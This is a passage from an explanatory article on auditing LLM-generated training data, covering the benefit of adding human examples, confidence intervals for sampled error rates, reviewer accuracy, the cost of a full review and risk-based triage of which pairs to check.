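| CoQA (first questions in a conversation) | 64.0 | 60.8 | 26.6 |
| FairyTaleQA (children's stories) | 55.3 | 54.2 | 49.5 |
| QAConv (emails and discussions) | 51.6 | 50.6 | 45.2 |
| ROPES (applying a text to a new situation) | 72.7 | 73.0 | 64.9 |

*Word overlap with human reference answers, from 0 to 100.*

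Replacing the first 90% of the human examples lowered scores by at most about three points, while replacing the last 10% lowered them by between 5 and 34. The pattern was the same on the fact-checking datasets. Ashok and May then looked more closely at the last few per cent, with 5,000 examples in nearly every dataset. They ran each question-answering test three times, and in all 12 runs a model trained with 125 human examples scored higher than one trained with none. The gains ranged from 2.5 to 32 points.

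They also estimated how many generated examples it would take to match the benefit of 200 more human ones. For one fact-checking dataset the estimate was about 17,000, or roughly 85 generated examples for each human one. For another it averaged about 1,200, but individual estimates varied so much that some were negative.

Part of the benefit is probably stylistic. The test answers came from the same human datasets, and GPT-3.5's answers were longer than the human ones. A hundred or so human examples may be enough to teach a model how long an answer should be and how people word it, just as ReAlign got much of its benefit from rewriting 5% of the answers. That helps a builder who wants the trained model to sound like the original experts, but it doesn't show that 125 checked pairs would make up for false statements in the other 4,875. Rewritten pairs also keep more human content than the generated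 examples did, so the harm should be smaller for a fully rewritten dataset than for a fully generated one.

### What a random sample can show

A confidence interval gives the range of true error rates that are reasonably consistent with a random sample. A 95% interval comes from a method that captures the true rate in about 95 of every 100 samples. If a reviewer finds a share *p* of faulty pairs in a sample of *n*, the Wilson interval, which works well for small samples, is

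(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²]) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

For the five hallucinations in WebInstruct's 50 pairs, this gives a range of about 4% to 21%, or 0.4 to 2.1 million of the 10 million pairs. A more cautious method gives 3% to 22%.

Checking more pairs narrows the range of plausible error rates only slowly. In *WixQA* (2025), two experts read 250 of the 6,221 pairs that a language model wrote from a company's help pages and found over 90% of the answers correct. In *Fine-tuning Large Language Models for Improving Factuality in Legal Question Answering* (2025), three lawyers read 100 generated answers and rated fewer than 4% as low quality.

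| Sample | Faulty pairs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 40 answers about studying abroad | 11 | 16–43% |
| 50 WebInstruct pairs | 5 | 4–21% |
| 100 legal answers | 3 at most | 1–8% |
| 250 pairs from help pages | 24 at most | 7–14% |

*The last two intervals assume the highest number of faults consistent with the report.*

Hosen's 40 answers were enough to condemn the dataset, because even an error rate of 16% would be far too high for advice about visas and scholarships. A sample of that size can't clear a good dataset. If a reviewer finds no faults in *n* pairs, the highest error rate that remains plausible, again at 95% confidence, is

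1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3 ÷ *n*

With 50 clean pairs this is 5.8%, or 213 of the 3,667 answers in the Oxford warmth study.

| To show an error rate below | Clean pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

These numbers hardly depend on the size of the dataset. A sample of 299 pairs is as informative about five million pairs as about 50,000, provided it is random and comes from the final version of the data. The first 299 pairs in a file are unsuitable because they may all come from one forum or one early batch.

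Showing that the error rate is below 1% takes 299 pairs if the sample contains no faults, but 473 if it contains one. Even a dataset with a true error rate of 0.5% will produce a fault-free sample of 299 only about 22% of the time. The builder should therefore fix the sample size in advance and accept the resulting confidence interval, because anyone who keeps drawing new samples will eventually get one without faults.

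Errors can also be concentrated in one subject even when the overall rate is low. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 pairs concern medicines and that the rewriter damaged a fifth of those but almost none of the others. The overall error rate would be about 0.4%, and a random sample of 299 would contain about six medical pairs, probably with only one faulty pair among them. If errors about medicines matter more than others, the medical pairs need their own sample or a full review.

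### When reviewers miss faults or see faults that aren't there

All this arithmetic assumes that the reviewer is always right. The fault rate that a reviewer reports is actually

reported rate = *es* + (1 − *e*)*f*

where *e* is the true error rate, *s* the detection rate (the share of faulty pairs that the reviewer flags) and *f* the false alarm rate (the share of sound pairs that the reviewer flags). With a detection rate of 60% and a false alarm rate of 5%, a dataset in which 10% of pairs are faulty will appear to have 10.5%. This looks accurate only because the missed faults and the false alarms nearly cancel out. If just 1% of pairs are faulty, the same reviewer will report about 5.6%, and most of the flagged pairs will be fine.

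A builder who has measured both rates with planted errors can work backwards:

*e* = (reported rate − *f*) ÷ (*s* − *f*)

Missed faults also weaken the evidence from a clean sample. If a reviewer catches 60% of faults and never raises a false alarm, it takes 498 pairs without a flag, instead of 299, to show an error rate below 1%. If the reviewer never notices a certain kind of fault, checking more pairs can't show that it is rare.

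Both kinds of mistake occur in real projects. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) examined two datasets that pair English sentences with their translations into formal logic. In one dataset, GPT-4 had written the translations, and the builders said people had checked the 1,000 in the test set. Brunello and colleagues checked the first 100 and found 42 wrong. For *skLEP* (2025), a set of language tests in Slovak, a native speaker marked 30 machine translations as needing an edit, but other annotators agreed about only 14. One of the native speaker's edits introduced an error by repeating a word.

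The same quantities give the residual error rate after a full review. If reviewers drop every pair they flag, it is

*e*(1 − *s*) ÷ [*e*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*)]

The top of the fraction is the faulty pairs that got through, and the bottom is all the pairs that remain. The calculation is the same as for an automatic checker. For 10,000 pairs with an error rate of 10%, a detection rate of 60% and a false alarm rate of 5%, it gives these results:

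| Review | Faulty pairs left | Sound pairs left | Residual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10% |
| One reviewer | 400 | 8,550 | 4.5% |
| Two reviewers, independent mistakes | 160 | 8,120 | 1.9% |
| Two reviewers, identical mistakes | 400 | 8,550 | 4.5% |

Results for two real reviewers will fall somewhere between the last two rows. Repairing flagged pairs instead of dropping them keeps the sound pairs that were flagged by mistake. If every repair is correct, 4% of the pairs will still be faulty after one reviewer.

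To cut the error rate from 10% to 1% in one pass, with the same rate of false alarms, a reviewer would have to catch about 91% of the faults. Starting with better data is often easier. If a narrower prompt or a better chatbot lowers the initial error rate to 2%, the reviewer who catches only 60% of the faults will reduce it to about 0.9%.

### What a full review costs

Huawei's experts spent 129 person-days on their 6,000 pairs, including the initial sorting and quality control. That is about 47 pairs per person per day. At this pace, all 52,000 pairs in Alpaca would take about 1,100 person-days, or five years' work for one person. Having a second person review every pair would double the work.

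Annotators on a later project at Huawei worked faster. They each cleaned about 80 pairs a day from real users' conversations, and nearly 100 a day when CoachLM had already revised the pairs. Liu and colleagues attribute a gain of 15–20% to CoachLM after allowing for the annotators' growing experience. At 80 to 100 pairs a day, 52,000 pairs would take 520 to 650 person-days.

All of these people were rewriting answers as well as reading them, so comparing a short polished pair with its original should take less time. If it takes two minutes, which is only a guess, one person can check 240 pairs in an eight-hour day.

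| Pairs read | Days at the Huawei experts' pace | Days at two minutes a pair |
|---|---|---|
| 299 | 6 | 1 |
| 3,319 (the smart-home dataset) | 71 | 14 |
| 5,200 (a tenth of Alpaca) | 112 | 22 |
| 52,000 (all of Alpaca) | 1,118 | 217 |

A full review is therefore realistic for a few thousand short pairs, but rarely for 50,000. A proper random sample takes so little work by comparison that a builder has hardly any reason to check only 50 pairs. The two-minute figure covers only the check for faithfulness. Checking whether an answer is true can take much longer, especially if the reviewer has to find a source first.

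### Choosing the pairs most likely to be faulty

As a middle option between checking a sample and checking every pair, a builder can have people read the riskiest pairs. These include pairs in which a number changed or a hedge disappeared, pairs the chatbot edited heavily, and pairs about medicine, law or money. Tests of this approach on other kinds of data have been encouraging, but how well it works depends heavily on how the builder ranks the pairs.

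*Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (Metzger, 2026) compared several ways to choose which of some 46,000 machine translations of Buddhist scriptures to review. An estimated 2.9% of the translations had a major error. Reviewing a random 20% would find about 20% of the major errors, and reviewing the 20% with the most unusual lengths would have found 25.9%. The best simple score combined how unusual the source passage was with how much the translation differed from those of other models. Reviewing the 20% ranked highest by this score would have found 60.6% of the major errors, or about 55% on passages not used to tune it. Even then, fewer than one in ten of the selected translations had a major error.

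Scores from three stronger language models predicted errors much better. In a sample of 3,000 translations, the 10% with the riskiest scores contained 81.6% of the major errors. But the same three models had also labelled the errors, this time with a human translation for comparison, so their scores may match those labels more closely than they would match a person's. Metzger, who has formal training in the language, separately judged 500 of the translations, and the models' scores were still the best predictor of errors.

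Brunello and colleagues also used a language model, Gemma 4, to check each logic translation and propose corrections for those it judged faulty. A simulated reviewer then read the doubtful translations first. In one dataset, 90% of the translations were right after the reviewer had read about 20% of them, and in the other after about 5%. With the original datasets in random order, the reviewer would have had to read 76% to reach the same level. The simulated reviewer never made a mistake, and part of the gain came from accepting Gemma's corrections unread. When the researchers gave three models a dataset that was already correct, the models' changes introduced errors into up to 5% of it.

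*ACT as Human* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measured how replacing some of a chatbot's labels with human ones affected the models trained on them. GPT-4o labelled six sets of images and short texts, then estimated how likely each label was to be wrong. Models trained on GPT-4o's labels alone scored 2.9 to 10.2 points lower than models trained on human labels. When human labels replaced the most doubtful 10% to 34% and the researchers adjusted the training loss to suit the mixture, the gap fell below two points in five of the six sets. With the ordinary loss, the gap was between one and six points. All the tasks had short, fixed answers, so errors were easier to define than in a paragraph of advice.

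Any ranking also decides which faults nobody will see. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, ranked 720 answers about financial tables and scientific claims, half of which they had made wrong on purpose. Their score was

review value = risk × ease of repair × impact ÷ cost of review

With time to review 20% of the answers, reviewers would have seen 56 of the 60 with a wrong number and none of the 60 that overstated a claim. This is almost inevitable because the formula favors answers that are easy to repair, and a wrong number is easier to correct from the table than an overstated claim. But reviewers in a polishing project would get much the same result if they worked from a list of changed numbers. They would find the altered refund period and never reach the answers that had lost the word "probably". Ease of repair also matters less for training data, because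 a builder can drop a faulty pair or go back to the original.

Low-risk groups still contain errors. In Metzger's study, among the 20% of translations initially ranked safest, 1.8% had major errors and 10% had at least one error of any kind. A builder who also samples the low-risk pairs should record the two error rates separately, because the rate among risky pairs can't be used to estimate the rate among the rest.

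Suppose that rules and an LLM judge flag 5,000 of 52,000 pairs, and that reviewers read all of these plus 299 random pairs from the other 47,000. At two minutes a pair, this takes one person about 22 working days. If six of the 299 are faulty, the unread pairs probably contain about 940 more, with a 95% interval of roughly 430 to 2,030. This estimate doesn't allow for faults that the reviewers missed. If the chatbot turned "might" into "will" in four of the six, the builder can write a rule to search all 47,000 pairs for that change.
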